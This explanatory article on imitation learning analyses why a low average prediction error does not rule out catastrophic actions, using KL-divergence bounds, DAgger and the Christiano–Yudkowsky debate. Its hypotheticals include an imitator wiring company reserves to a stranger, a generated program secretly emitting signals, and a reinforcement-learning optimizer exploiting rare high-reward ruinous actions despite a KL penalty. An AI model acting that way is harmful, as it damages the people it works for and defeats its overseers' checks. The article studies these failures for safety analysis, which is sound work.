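# Can an imitation learner with very low prediction error still cause a catastrophe?

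## What is imitation learning, and what does its prediction error measure?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by learning to predict what someone else would do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, contrast it with reinforcement learning, where a reward signal scores the program's own attempts. An imitation learner gets examples of behaviour instead. Engineers tend to choose imitation learning when showing a task is easier than writing a formula for doing it well. They have used it for self-driving cars, helicopter flight, robot control, video games and text generation.

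The method also appeals to some people who worry about the safety of powerful AI systems, because a program that does what a careful person would do should be about as safe as that person, provided it predicts the person correctly. But no program predicts people perfectly, and the usual error measures are averages over many decisions, most of them routine. A single bad decision at the wrong moment can do more harm than thousands of small mistakes, yet it may barely change the average.

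### Learning from an office worker

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers that captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, plus an occasional screenshot, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. The aim is to build AI agents that can do office work on their own. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* quotes a spokesperson on the reason: the models need real examples of how people use computers. (In June Meta was about to pause the programme for an unstated period over security concerns, as reported by Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*.)

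Suppose that one such worker handles expense claims, and that a program trains on months of recordings. The worker is the *demonstrator*, the person or policy whose actions the program copies. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *imitator* is the policy that training produces. It predicts the demonstrator's actions and then acts on its predictions, often by choosing an action at random according to the predicted probabilities. The simplest way to train an imitator from recordings is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning, the technique that also trains programs to label photographs. Each recorded situation is an input, and the worker's action in that situation is the output the program learns to predict.

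### Counting mistakes

The crudest measure of the imitator's mistakes is *0-1 error*, the share of decisions on which it picks a different action from the demonstrator. This works well enough if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, but people mostly don't. Suppose the worker approves 90% of hotel bills over $500 and queries the rest, and nothing on the screen shows which ones will be queried. A perfect copy of the worker, approving 90% of these bills at random, would disagree with the worker 18% of the time. An imitator that approved every bill would disagree only 10% of the time, so it would score better even though it would never query one.

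*Log loss* avoids this. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the imitator gave to the action the demonstrator took, measured in nats. If the imitator gave that action a probability of 80%, the loss is 0.22 nats, and if it gave 20%, the loss is 1.61 nats. The imitator that approves everything gives zero probability to a query, so its loss is infinite the first time the worker makes one.

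Write $p(a)$ for the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in some situation, and $q(a)$ for the imitator's prediction. The expected log loss, also called cross-entropy, then splits exactly in two:

$$-\sum_a p(a)\ln q(a) \;=\; -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a) \;+\; \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The first term on the right is the demonstrator's *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is and which the imitator cannot change. The second is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), the extra loss from predicting with the imitator's probabilities instead of the demonstrator's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

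If the imitator predicts 80% approval and 20% queries for those hotel bills, its expected log loss is 0.362 nats, of which 0.325 is the worker's entropy and only 0.037 is KL divergence. A second worker who followed a fixed rule based only on what the screen shows would have zero entropy. If an imitator of that worker had the same loss, all 0.362 nats would be KL divergence, about ten times as much as in the first case. We can't distinguish these cases from the loss alone.

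The entropy also depends on what the recordings contain. For text, *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) treats the entropy as a floor that depends on the language and on how much preceding text the model can see, but not on how good the model is. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) traces this floor to latent context, which is information relevant to the output but missing from the input. Some of this information could in principle be supplied, such as the result of another medical test for a diagnosis, but some could not, because the right answer is partly a matter of taste.

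Suppose the worker queries only the 10% of bills that a colleague has phoned to warn about, and the software doesn't record phone calls. An imitator that queries a random 10% of bills would have a KL divergence of zero on the recorded situations, but it would still approve nine in ten of the bills the colleague warned about.

Nobody knows how much of a real language model's loss is the floor set by the entropy of the data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the average log loss of the company's base models on its own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. On a fixed dataset, the entropy cancels when one loss is subtracted from another, so the total drop of 0.23 should be a drop in KL divergence. This assumes the figures correct for a change in how the models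 split text into units, a concern Zvi Mowshowitz raises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The recent model's remaining KL divergence would be 0.11 if the floor were 0.65, but 0.41 if the floor were 0.35. OpenAI lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of the measure.

Researchers can estimate a floor by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and extrapolating, but the estimate depends on the fit. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a fitted floor of about 0.317 nats per byte for one collection of recent text, and shows that the share of the reducible loss its method recovers changes when a different floor is assumed. Measurement is easier when the demonstrator is itself a program. For example, developers who train a small model to copy a large one can read both models' probabilities and compute the KL divergence directly.

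### Averages, totals and unfamiliar situations

All these figures are *average error*, meaning error per decision. *Total error* is the sum over every decision in a run. Log loss can be summed this way because the probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and logarithms turn products into sums. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) expresses the training objective as such a sum and measures an imitator by how far its distribution over complete sequences is from the demonstrator's. An average KL divergence of 0.001 nats per decision adds up to 125 nats over 250 working days at 500 decisions a day, and to 125,000 nats across a thousand copies of the imitator. Whether something goes wrong anywhere in that work depends on the total, so a low average is reassuring only if we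 also know how many decisions it covers.

The average error also depends on which situations it covers. The *training distribution* is how often each kind of situation occurs in the training data, and the *deployment distribution* is how often each occurs once the imitator is in use. Any difference between them is *distribution shift*. Foster and colleagues define the error of behaviour cloning over the situations that the demonstrator's actions lead to, but the imitator's actions can lead to others. If a worker never leaves a payment form half finished, there are no recordings of how to recover from that. An imitator that once leaves a form half finished then has to act in a situation where nobody has measured its error. Distribution shift can also come from changes the imitator didn't cause, such as the company switching banks.

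### From errors to harm

Log loss does not measure harm. Evaluating outcomes requires a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is, and *expected utility*, the average utility over all the ways a run could go, weighted by their probabilities. Foster and colleagues use an equivalent measure, expected reward, to compare the demonstrator with the imitator.

*Stakes* are the largest difference in utility that one decision can make. Foster and colleagues define a related formal quantity, the recoverability parameter, as the most expected reward that a single departure from the demonstrator's choice can lose if the demonstrator handles everything afterwards. Most of the expenses worker's mistakes would take a few minutes to tidy up. Pressing the button that wires the company's reserves to a stranger would lose nearly everything, because competent work afterwards won't bring the money back.

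A *catastrophe* here means an outcome so bad and irreversible that it must not happen even once. Expected utility alone doesn't capture this. A policy that gains 100 units on almost every run and loses ten million on one run in a million still has an expected utility of about 90. Someone who regards the large loss as a catastrophe will also want to know the probability that it happens at least once across all the runs.

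### How much of a language model is an imitator?

Predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a special case of behaviour cloning, as Rohatgi and colleagues point out. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, is therefore large-scale imitation. OpenAI describes the later stages as ways of drawing out what the model learned in pretraining, by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on demonstrations, where people write model answers for the program to predict, is also behaviour cloning, but with a more select group of demonstrators. Reinforcement learning is not behaviour cloning, because it rewards the model's own outputs for their results, whether or not a person would have produced them.

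The non-imitative part of training is large. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Guarantees about imitators therefore apply most directly to base models and to models fine-tuned only on demonstrations. After heavy reinforcement learning, a model's pretraining loss is a much weaker guide to how closely its actions match anyone's.

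### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the critical junctures

The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether accurate imitation is safe in December 2015, before these models existed. They did so on Arbital, a website for explaining and debating such topics, in a discussion of "genies". Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a genie as an artificial general intelligence that follows a series of human orders, each limited in scope, and that can check with the user before and during a task.

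Christiano thought that so much checking would soon become impractical, and proposed a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the original genie would consult a human, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. The rest of the time, it predicts the human's response and acts on that prediction. The human is the demonstrator, the orders are the actions, and each real consultation is a *query*, a request for the demonstrator to choose the action instead of the imitator.

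He made two claims about this design. The weak claim was that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the real genie would have failed catastrophically too. The strong claim was that, if the human behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to seem "obviously and badly wrong". The weak claim is close to a tautology, and it leaves safety dependent on how accurate the predictions are. The strong claim would be much more useful, because one might expect a capable system to avoid glaring mistakes even if it makes plenty of subtle ones.

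Yudkowsky (2015) accepted the weak claim with provisos. One was that the human must give the same orders after 99 simulated exchanges, which the human never experienced, as after 99 real ones. But he doubted that the genies people would want to build could make "knowably reliably accurate predictions at all the most critical junctures".

He objected to the strong claim by asking who decides what is obvious. Suppose a human can look into ten barrels and an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls, the AI predicts "red", and the human is appalled. As with the unrecorded phone call, the prediction was reasonable given the data, but the human could see that it was wrong. He also worried that small divergences, each reasonable, could add up to a disaster over many rounds.

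Christiano argued that mispredicting people mostly leads to harmless failures. A predictor doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to foresee that people won't give orders that predictably get them killed, and an ordinary mistake about what someone wants doesn't make a machine competently pursue alien goals. This argument is persuasive when people respond uniformly and the predictor can see the danger, but much weaker when the right order depends on something only the human can see, or when the danger is unlike anything in the data. The two men disagreed more about whether errors would happen when the stakes were high than about the size of the average error.

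Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2018, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano had proposed combining many imitations of a human into a more capable system, training a new model to imitate that system, and repeating the process. Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. But it was not obvious to him how fast that safety degrades as the imitation becomes less exact, and he thought the answer depended on how the difference between the imitation and the person is measured.

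His test case was an AI-written program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also secretly makes the computer's memory emit mobile phone signals. If "close" means a small Euclidean distance between outputs, he expected the protection against such hidden extras to vanish quickly under adversarial changes. If the imitator is known for certain to behave exactly like Christiano but "5 IQ points dumber", the protection is fairly good. If it only passes the Turing test, meaning a human can't tell it from a human, there is no protection against anything a human can't detect. Training on log loss reduces KL divergence, not any of these distances directly, and KL divergence weights a nat of error on a greeting the same as a nat of error on a wire transfer.

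Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He expected imperfect imitators to "mess up all over the place", but hoped to keep them safe even if they were much less capable than the original. He was counting on closer oversight of each model by a smarter one, and on separate techniques for improving worst-case behaviour.

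## How can a tiny average error leave room for a catastrophe?

A low average error limits how often an imitator departs from its demonstrator, but not how much harm each departure can do. A short calculation shows this and gives the strongest guarantee about catastrophes that a low error can support.

### Frequency, probability and stakes

Imagine a run of $T$ decisions in which the imitator takes the first few and the demonstrator takes the rest. If the handover comes one decision later, only one decision changes hands, so any change in expected utility is due to that decision. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end, one decision at a time, turns a pure demonstrator run into a pure imitator run. The total difference in expected utility is therefore a sum of single-decision differences:

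$$J(p)-J(q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_s d_t(s)\sum_a\big[p(a\mid s)-q(a\mid s)\big]\,Q_t(s,a)$$

Here $J$ is the expected utility of a run, and $p$ and $q$ are the demonstrator's and the imitator's action probabilities. $d_t(s)$ is the probability that the imitator faces situation $s$ at decision $t$ after making all the earlier choices itself. $Q_t(s,a)$ is the expected utility of taking action $a$ there and then leaving the rest of the run to the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning researchers call this identity the *performance difference lemma*.

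Each term is the product of how often a situation comes up, how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are, and how much utility depends on the action. Prediction error depends on the first two factors but not the third.

Suppose that the expenses imitator makes 125,000 decisions a year and picks a wrong action 1% of the time in every kind of situation. A wrong action on a routine claim wastes $2 of someone's time, so these errors cost about $2,500 a year. Once a year the imitator also moves the company's $50 million reserves between accounts, and a wrong action there sends the money to a stranger. That decision contributes only 1/125,000 of the average error, but its expected loss is $500,000, or 99.5% of the total. If further training removed every mistake on routine claims but didn't change the error rate on the transfer, the overall error rate would fall from 1% to 0.000008%,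 while the expected loss would fall by only about 0.5%.

A second form of the lemma sums over the situations that the demonstrator's choices lead to, which are where developers usually measure error. But $Q$ must then be calculated with the imitator finishing the run, including in unfamiliar situations where it may do much worse.

Foster and colleagues prove that the gap in expected reward between the learner and the expert is at most the full range of possible reward multiplied by the probability that they disagree at least once in a run. If the lowest possible reward means ruin, this bound is reassuring only when that probability is tiny.

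### What a low total guarantees

Consider a catastrophe that the demonstrator never causes. Let $P_d(\tau)$ be the probability of a complete run $\tau$ when the demonstrator acts, and $P_i(\tau)$ its probability when the imitator acts. Each is a product of action probabilities and of the environment's responses to those actions. The responses are the same in both products, so they cancel in the ratio, and the KL divergence between whole runs is the sum of the divergences at each decision, averaged over the demonstrator's runs:

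$$K=\sum_\tau P_d(\tau)\ln\frac{P_d(\tau)}{P_i(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim P_d}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

This is the *chain rule* for KL divergence, and it makes $K$ equal to the average error per decision times the number of decisions. Now take all the runs that the demonstrator might produce, none of which contains the catastrophe. The imitator's probability of producing one of these is

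$$\sum_{\tau:\,P_d(\tau)>0}P_i(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{P_d}\!\left[e^{-\ln\left(P_d(\tau)/P_i(\tau)\right)}\right]\;\ge\; e^{-K}$$

Finally, by Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the imitator causes the catastrophe with probability at most $1-e^{-K}$. This bound holds however badly the imitator behaves after it leaves the demonstrator's paths, because it can only leave them by making an error on them, and $K$ already includes that error.

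At an average error of one millionth of a nat per decision, the ceiling rises with the number of decisions like this:

| Decisions | Total KL (nats) | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

An error per decision that is reassuring over an afternoon's work can offer almost no reassurance over a career. One imitator handling expenses for a year would have a ceiling of about 12%. To keep the ceiling below 1% for a thousand such imitators over a year, the average error would have to be under $8\times10^{-11}$ nats.

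Language models are far from these figures. If the recent OpenAI model's remaining divergence were 0.11 nats per unit of text, the lower of the two guesses given earlier, the ceiling would pass 98% within 40 units. The model may still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any given paragraph, because nearly all its error may lie in harmless choices of wording, but we can't tell from the loss alone.

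The cancelling step in the proof assumes that the environment responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), a theoretical analysis of an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help, calls an environment like this "fair" and argues that without fairness it is unclear what imitation achieves. The unrecorded phone call from the expenses office breaks this assumption because an approval that is safe from a worker who has heard the warnings is unsafe from an imitator that hasn't, so even zero divergence on the recordings guarantees nothing. The ceiling also assumes that the environment hasn't changed since the recordings were made.

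Assuming that the demonstrator never causes the catastrophe is an idealisation, but the argument still works if the demonstrator has a small chance of causing it. If that chance is one in a million per run, a total divergence of 0.01 nats still limits the imitator's chance to about 1%. If the demonstrator's chance is 1%, the limit rises to about 3.1%.

### One bad decision per run

An imitator can reach the ceiling of $1-e^{-K}$. Suppose it matches the demonstrator exactly on 999,999 decisions out of a million. On the remaining one, the demonstrator always cancels a fraudulent transfer, but the imitator approves it with probability $\delta$. The demonstrator's entropy on that decision is zero, and the imitator's log loss exceeds it by $-\ln(1-\delta)$. If $\delta$ is 63.2%, the excess is 1 nat, which averages to one millionth of a nat per decision over the run. This is the error in the third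 row of the table, and the imitator still causes the catastrophe 63% of the time.

Another imitator could have the same average error and never cause any harm, because all its error is in choosing between "Thanks" and "Thank you". A third might face a ruinous button at every decision and press it with a probability of about one in a million each time. It would also ruin 63% of its runs. For a given total error, the ceiling depends on whether the error falls on ruinous actions, not on whether it is concentrated or spread out.

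Running many copies weakens the guarantee in the same way as running one copy for longer. If $N$ copies work separately and each has a total divergence of $K$, their combined divergence is $NK$. So although each copy making 10,000 decisions has a ceiling of 1%, a hundred such copies together fall in the third row, and a thousand fall in the fourth.

Copies can also check one another by voting on each decision, which makes rare errors rarer but makes an error more likely if each copy would probably make it. If three copies vote and each is wrong 1% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. But each copy approves the fraudulent transfer with probability 63%, and a vote raises the chance of approval to 69%.

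### The price of a small chance of disaster

Log loss penalizes an imitator much more for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's action than for giving a low probability to an action the demonstrator never takes. Suppose the demonstrator always cancels. If the imitator gives cancelling a probability of only 1%, the loss on each such decision is 4.6 nats. If it gives cancelling 99% and a ruinous approval 1%, the loss is $-\ln(0.99)$, or 0.010 nats. In general, a small probability $\delta$ on an action that the demonstrator never takes produces a loss of $-\ln(1-\delta)$, which is very nearly $\delta$.

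The imitator that queried 20% of hotel bills instead of 10% had a divergence of 0.037 nats, more than three times the divergence that a 1% chance of ruin would add. Hotel bills also come up thousands of times a year, so training to reduce log loss would do far more to correct the query rate than to remove the chance of ruin.

Log loss penalizes moving probability onto an action the demonstrator never takes more than moving the same amount between actions the demonstrator does take. If the worker chooses evenly between two couriers and the imitator picks one of them 51% of the time, the loss rises by only 0.0002 nats. Moving the same one percentage point onto an action the worker never takes raises it fifty times as much. This is why $K$ controls new catastrophes more tightly than ordinary losses. A total of 0.01 nats allows at most a 1% chance of something the demonstrator never does, but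 it can shift an even choice from 50% to 57%. Foster and colleagues find a matching pattern in their guarantees, which are weaker for demonstrators who act partly at random, to the extent that their random choices affect the outcome.

Other measures of error put different ceilings on the probability of a catastrophe. With 0-1 error and a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the ceiling is the expected number of mistakes per run. A learner with an error rate of one in a million could therefore cause a catastrophe in every run of a million decisions. With KL divergence, a catastrophe can't be certain, because the loss would then be infinite, but for short runs the ceiling is almost the same as with 0-1 error.

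A more useful measure would be *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. If it is 1% over complete runs, the imitator's chance of a catastrophe is at most one percentage point above the demonstrator's. But computing it requires the demonstrator's actual probabilities, while log loss requires only a record of what the demonstrator did. Total variation, like KL divergence, also doesn't account for how bad an event is.

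Log loss discourages an imitator from giving any action, even a ruinous one, a probability of exactly zero, because the penalty is infinite if the demonstrator takes that action. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) measures behaviour cloning by the KL divergence between whole runs, and relies on a minimum probability for every action to keep that divergence under control. In its main guarantee, the minimum is one divided by the number of demonstrations. With 10,000 demonstrations, a ruinous button that was available throughout a run of 100 decisions would have about a 1% chance of being pressed. An ordinary language model also gives every token a probability above zero, because its last step is a function called softmax.

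Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence removes this leniency. With the imitator's distribution first, the divergence is infinite if the imitator gives any probability to an action that the demonstrator never takes. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* bounds the divergence between whole runs in this direction. Under this bound, the imitator can't cause events that the demonstrator never would, though the demonstrator might cause some that the imitator never would. The result requires the imitator's errors to be small over its whole lifetime, not just eventually, and the imitator must be able to query the demonstrator.

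The advantage shrinks when the demonstrator is only almost certain to avoid the catastrophe. If a worker has a one-in-a-billion chance of wiring the reserves to a stranger, an imitator with a divergence of 0.01 nats in this direction can still have a chance of about one in 1,260. That is lower than 1%, but about 800,000 times the worker's risk. Developers also can't train on this divergence using recordings alone, because they would need to know how likely the demonstrator was to take each action the imitator proposes.

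A small leftover probability matters more when something other than chance selects the imitator's actions. Developers often train an imitator further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original imitator to keep its behavior close. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that the optimizer can exploit obscure possibilities to which the original imitator, being uncertain, still assigns some probability. If the original imitator gives a ruinous but highly rewarded action a one-in-a-million probability at one decision, always taking that action there adds 13.8 nats to the divergence. Over a run of 10,000 decisions that are otherwise unchanged, that averages 0.0014 nats per decision, so a penalty that looks strict on average may not prevent the action.

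### Leaving out a rare remark

The learner could ignore small probabilities, either by always taking the most likely action or by dropping every action whose probability is below some cut-off. This would remove the 1% chance of ruin, but it would also remove rare actions that the demonstrator sometimes has to take.

Yudkowsky raised a case of this kind in the 2015 debate. Suppose a human giving orders would say a certain important thing at least once in every 100 rounds, and that never saying it would be catastrophic. On any particular round, the human most likely won't say it, so predicting that they won't is reasonable. An imitator that always acts on the likeliest prediction will therefore never say it, and will cause a catastrophe without making an obvious mistake at any single step.

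Sampling from the predicted probabilities is better, but not good enough. If the imitator makes the remark with 1% probability on each round, regardless of what came before, it never makes the remark in about 37% ($0.99^{100}$) of 100-round runs.

Suppose the human makes the remark exactly once, with each of the 100 rounds equally likely. The imitator's total divergence from the human is then 0.995 nats, or about 0.01 per round, so at most 63% of its runs can be ones the human would never produce. The imitator reaches this limit exactly, since 37% of its runs lack the remark and 26% contain it more than once. If repeating the remark is harmless, the chance of catastrophe is 37%.

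Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that if the human had stayed silent for 99 rounds, the remark would be very likely on the last round, so leaving it out would be a large prediction error. That is true for an imitator that tracks the whole history. In the example, if the human has been silent so far, the correct probability of the remark rises from 1% on the first round to 50% on the 99th and 100% on the 100th, so an accurate imitator would make the remark even if it always took the most likely action.

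He answered that a system with only partial coverage of human behaviour might well make this error, and that there may be no final round, only a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds. The second point is stronger, because without a deadline there is no single round in which silence is clearly a large mistake. An imitator with a constant 1% chance of making the remark each round would complete its first 100-round silence after about 173 rounds on average, and would have thousands of such silences over a million rounds. Its average error could stay near a hundredth of a nat throughout.

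### When no score per decision is enough

In the comments on a July 2018 FAQ about Christiano's research agenda, a reader argued that weighting each decision by its stakes wouldn't generally repair the average. A policy can be written as a long list of probabilities, one for each action in each situation. Any average of scores for individual decisions, with fixed weights, is a linear function of that list, but most utility functions aren't. For example, a single wrong character can crash a program that is otherwise correct, but it makes no difference if the program is already broken.

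The reader was willing to add a separate penalty for the worst thing the policy might do in any situation, but doubted that this would cover everything. For example, several copies of an AI might have to meet at the same place, and a score for one copy's choice can't measure whether they do. Scoring longer episodes instead of single actions doesn't remove the problem, because a person can judge only fairly short episodes, and what matters may depend on many episodes together.

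Christiano answered that the simplest way to score a decision is by its marginal impact, the difference it makes given what the rest of the system does. He accepted that this can leave training stuck. If a prize requires three things to go right and the system currently gets none of them right, fixing one has no marginal effect. He proposed leaving such problems to the overseer, the person or system giving the scores, who could penalise a first mistake by considering how good the system will be after training. He also thought that any decision-maker faces similar difficulties, so the objection counts against his approach only if some rival AI handles them better. The penalty for catastrophes was meant only to stop the weights on rare, important decisions from growing too large.

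The performance difference lemma gives the gap in utility as a weighted sum over decisions. The weights depend on how often each situation comes up under the imitator's policy, so they change as the imitator changes.

Giving each error a fixed weight works well when errors are very rare. Suppose any wrong character ruins a 10,000-character program. If each character has a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong, counting every error as the loss of the whole program gives an expected loss of 10% of its value, close to the true 9.5%. If the chance is one in a thousand, the same calculation gives a loss of ten times the program's value, although nobody can lose more than the whole program. In his reply, Christiano handles this by having an overseer revise the scores, but the overseer has to know the stakes. An imitator trained only on recordings doesn't get that information.

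The ceiling of $1-e^{-K}$ avoids the problem within a run, because it applies to whole runs and doesn't assume any particular utility function. For multiple copies, it holds only if $K$ is measured over all of them together. Suppose two colleagues agree each morning on one of two meeting places, choosing each equally often, and always meet. If a separate imitator of each colleague is trained without a record of the agreement, it could reproduce that colleague's choices perfectly, with a divergence of zero. The two imitators would still go to different places half the time. The divergence measured over both together is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which gives a ceiling of exactly 50%.

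## What happens to the error when the imitator leaves the training distribution?

An imitator can leave the training distribution through its own mistakes or because the world changes. Training error limits how often the imitator's mistakes take it outside the distribution, but not how often changes in the world do.

### One slip that lasts

Suppose the expenses worker opens an employee's file and then enters 99 items in it, so a run is 100 decisions. The worker always opens the right file, but the imitator sometimes opens the wrong one and then enters all 99 items in the wrong person's file. The imitator hasn't learned to close a wrong file because nobody in the recordings had to.

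Suppose the imitator's 0-1 error per decision, averaged over the situations in the worker's own runs, is $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If mistakes had no effect on later decisions, we would expect $\varepsilon T = 0.1$ wrong decisions in a run of $T = 100$. But if all the error is in the choice of file, that choice is wrong in 10% of runs, and each wrong choice makes all 100 decisions wrong, so we would expect 10 wrong decisions per run. A test on the recordings would measure an error of 0.001 in both cases.

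Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this is about as bad as it gets. Suppose that each decision costs between 0 and 1, and that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the imitator's error rate at decision $t$ in the demonstrator's runs. The imitator makes its first mistake at decision $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$, because until then it has done exactly what the demonstrator would do. After that it can lose at most 1 on each of the $T-t+1$ decisions that remain, including the mistaken one. So

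$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

The file example reaches this limit because all its error comes at the first decision. If the error rate were 0.001 at every decision and no slip were ever repaired, the expected number of wrong decisions would be 4.9, about half as many, because a later slip leaves fewer decisions to go wrong. This number still grows with the square of the run length as long as $T\varepsilon$ is small.

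One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of making a mistake and the other from the damage a mistake can do. A catastrophe counts once however long the run continues, so only the first factor matters, and the probability of catastrophe is still at most the expected number of mistakes per run, $T\varepsilon$, or 10% here. Compounding error doesn't raise this limit but makes it easier to reach, because an imitator that has made one mistake may go on to make many more decisions in unfamiliar situations.

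### Labels for the imitator's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing examples. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The imitator then attempts the task, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation it reached. DAgger adds these labels to the recordings, trains a new imitator on all the data, and repeats. In early rounds the demonstrator can make some of the decisions, so that a poor imitator doesn't spend its runs in situations a better one would never reach. At the end, the developers keep the imitator that does best on validation data.

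In the expenses office, the second round would contain wrong files, each labelled "close this file". If the imitator learned to close them, a wrong choice would waste two decisions instead of 100.

The bound changes because $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the imitator itself reaches. Let $u$ be the recoverability parameter, the largest drop in performance that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator then takes over. The performance difference lemma limits the total drop to $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=2$ and the same error rate of 0.001, this is 0.2 instead of 10. When the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, $u$ doesn't grow with the run length, and the total drop is of order $T\varepsilon$.

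DAgger's guarantee is slightly weaker than this. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one imitator has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy over all the situations collected, which may be higher than the error on the original recordings because there is more to learn. The constant could exceed 0.2 in a run this short, though further rounds would shrink it. The result assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds required grows with the square of $uT$.

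The method is still in use. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to language-model agents, with a teacher policy supplying the labels. But it helps least with catastrophes. If a wrong action sends the company's reserves to a stranger, $u$ is the whole loss. The demonstrator also can't label a bad situation until the imitator has reached it, so for irreversible actions the developers need a simulation or someone to block the action.

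### When longer runs need no more recordings

The $T^2$ bound long made behaviour cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that it is often much better than this suggests if it uses log loss. Suppose a learner has recordings of $n$ complete runs and picks the policy with the lowest log loss from a collection of $|\Pi|$ candidates. Let $R$ be the range of possible total reward in a run. If the demonstrator is one of the candidates and always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

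$$J(p)-J(q)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates and 99% confidence, about 15,300 recordings are enough to keep the expected loss below 1% of $R$, however many decisions each run has.

The proof uses the fact that training on log loss fits the probabilities of whole runs. With enough recordings, the imitator is unlikely to depart from the demonstrator anywhere in a run. The probability of a departure is the same whether we follow the demonstrator's path or the imitator's, because the two coincide until the first departure. The proof can therefore switch from one path to the other without introducing an extra factor of $T$.

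This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who keep the average error fixed as runs get longer, so the total error rises. Foster and colleagues instead keep the number of recordings fixed. Longer recordings contain more decisions to learn from, and under their assumptions the guaranteed average error falls as fast as the run length rises. If doubling the run from 100 decisions to 200 also halves $\varepsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.0005, the upper limit on the chance of ever slipping stays at 10%. But the theorem doesn't improve the guarantee for a finished imitator with an error of 0.001 that is used for longer runs than it was trained on.

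If every decision can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows in proportion to the run length, which is still better than $T^2$. The bound gains another factor of $T$ if the learner fits a separate rule for each step, because each step then multiplies the number of candidates. Most neural networks avoid this by using the same parameters at every step. When the demonstrator acts partly at random, the bound generally shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings.

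For large networks, measuring complexity by counting candidate policies makes the bound useless. A billion parameters of 16 bits each give $\ln|\Pi|\approx 11$ billion, so the bound exceeds $R$ with fewer than about 90 billion recorded runs. Real networks learn from far fewer, so a better measure of complexity should give a better bound, but Foster and colleagues leave open which measure is right for policies in general.

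They also prove that, under the same assumptions, no method of querying the demonstrator can improve on log-loss cloning for every problem. Queries can still help a lot with particular problems. In one two-step example, the demonstrator draws its first action from a complicated distribution, but a simple second action can correct any first action. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated distribution, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction.

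### Imperfect models and imperfect demonstrators

The least realistic assumption is probably that one of the candidates matches the demonstrator exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that without this assumption, training on log loss can produce an imitator whose output gets worse as sequences get longer. They measure this with squared Hellinger distance, which is bounded and grows as two distributions overlap less.

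Xu, Yuan and Zhan argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) that the choice of measure is responsible. If we measure both the learner and the best available candidate by KL divergence over the whole run, the bound multiplies the best candidate's error by a factor close to 1, whatever the run length. This follows from the chain rule, which is exact for KL divergence but only approximate for squared Hellinger distance. The error from having too few recordings still grows in proportion to $T$, but more data can reduce it.

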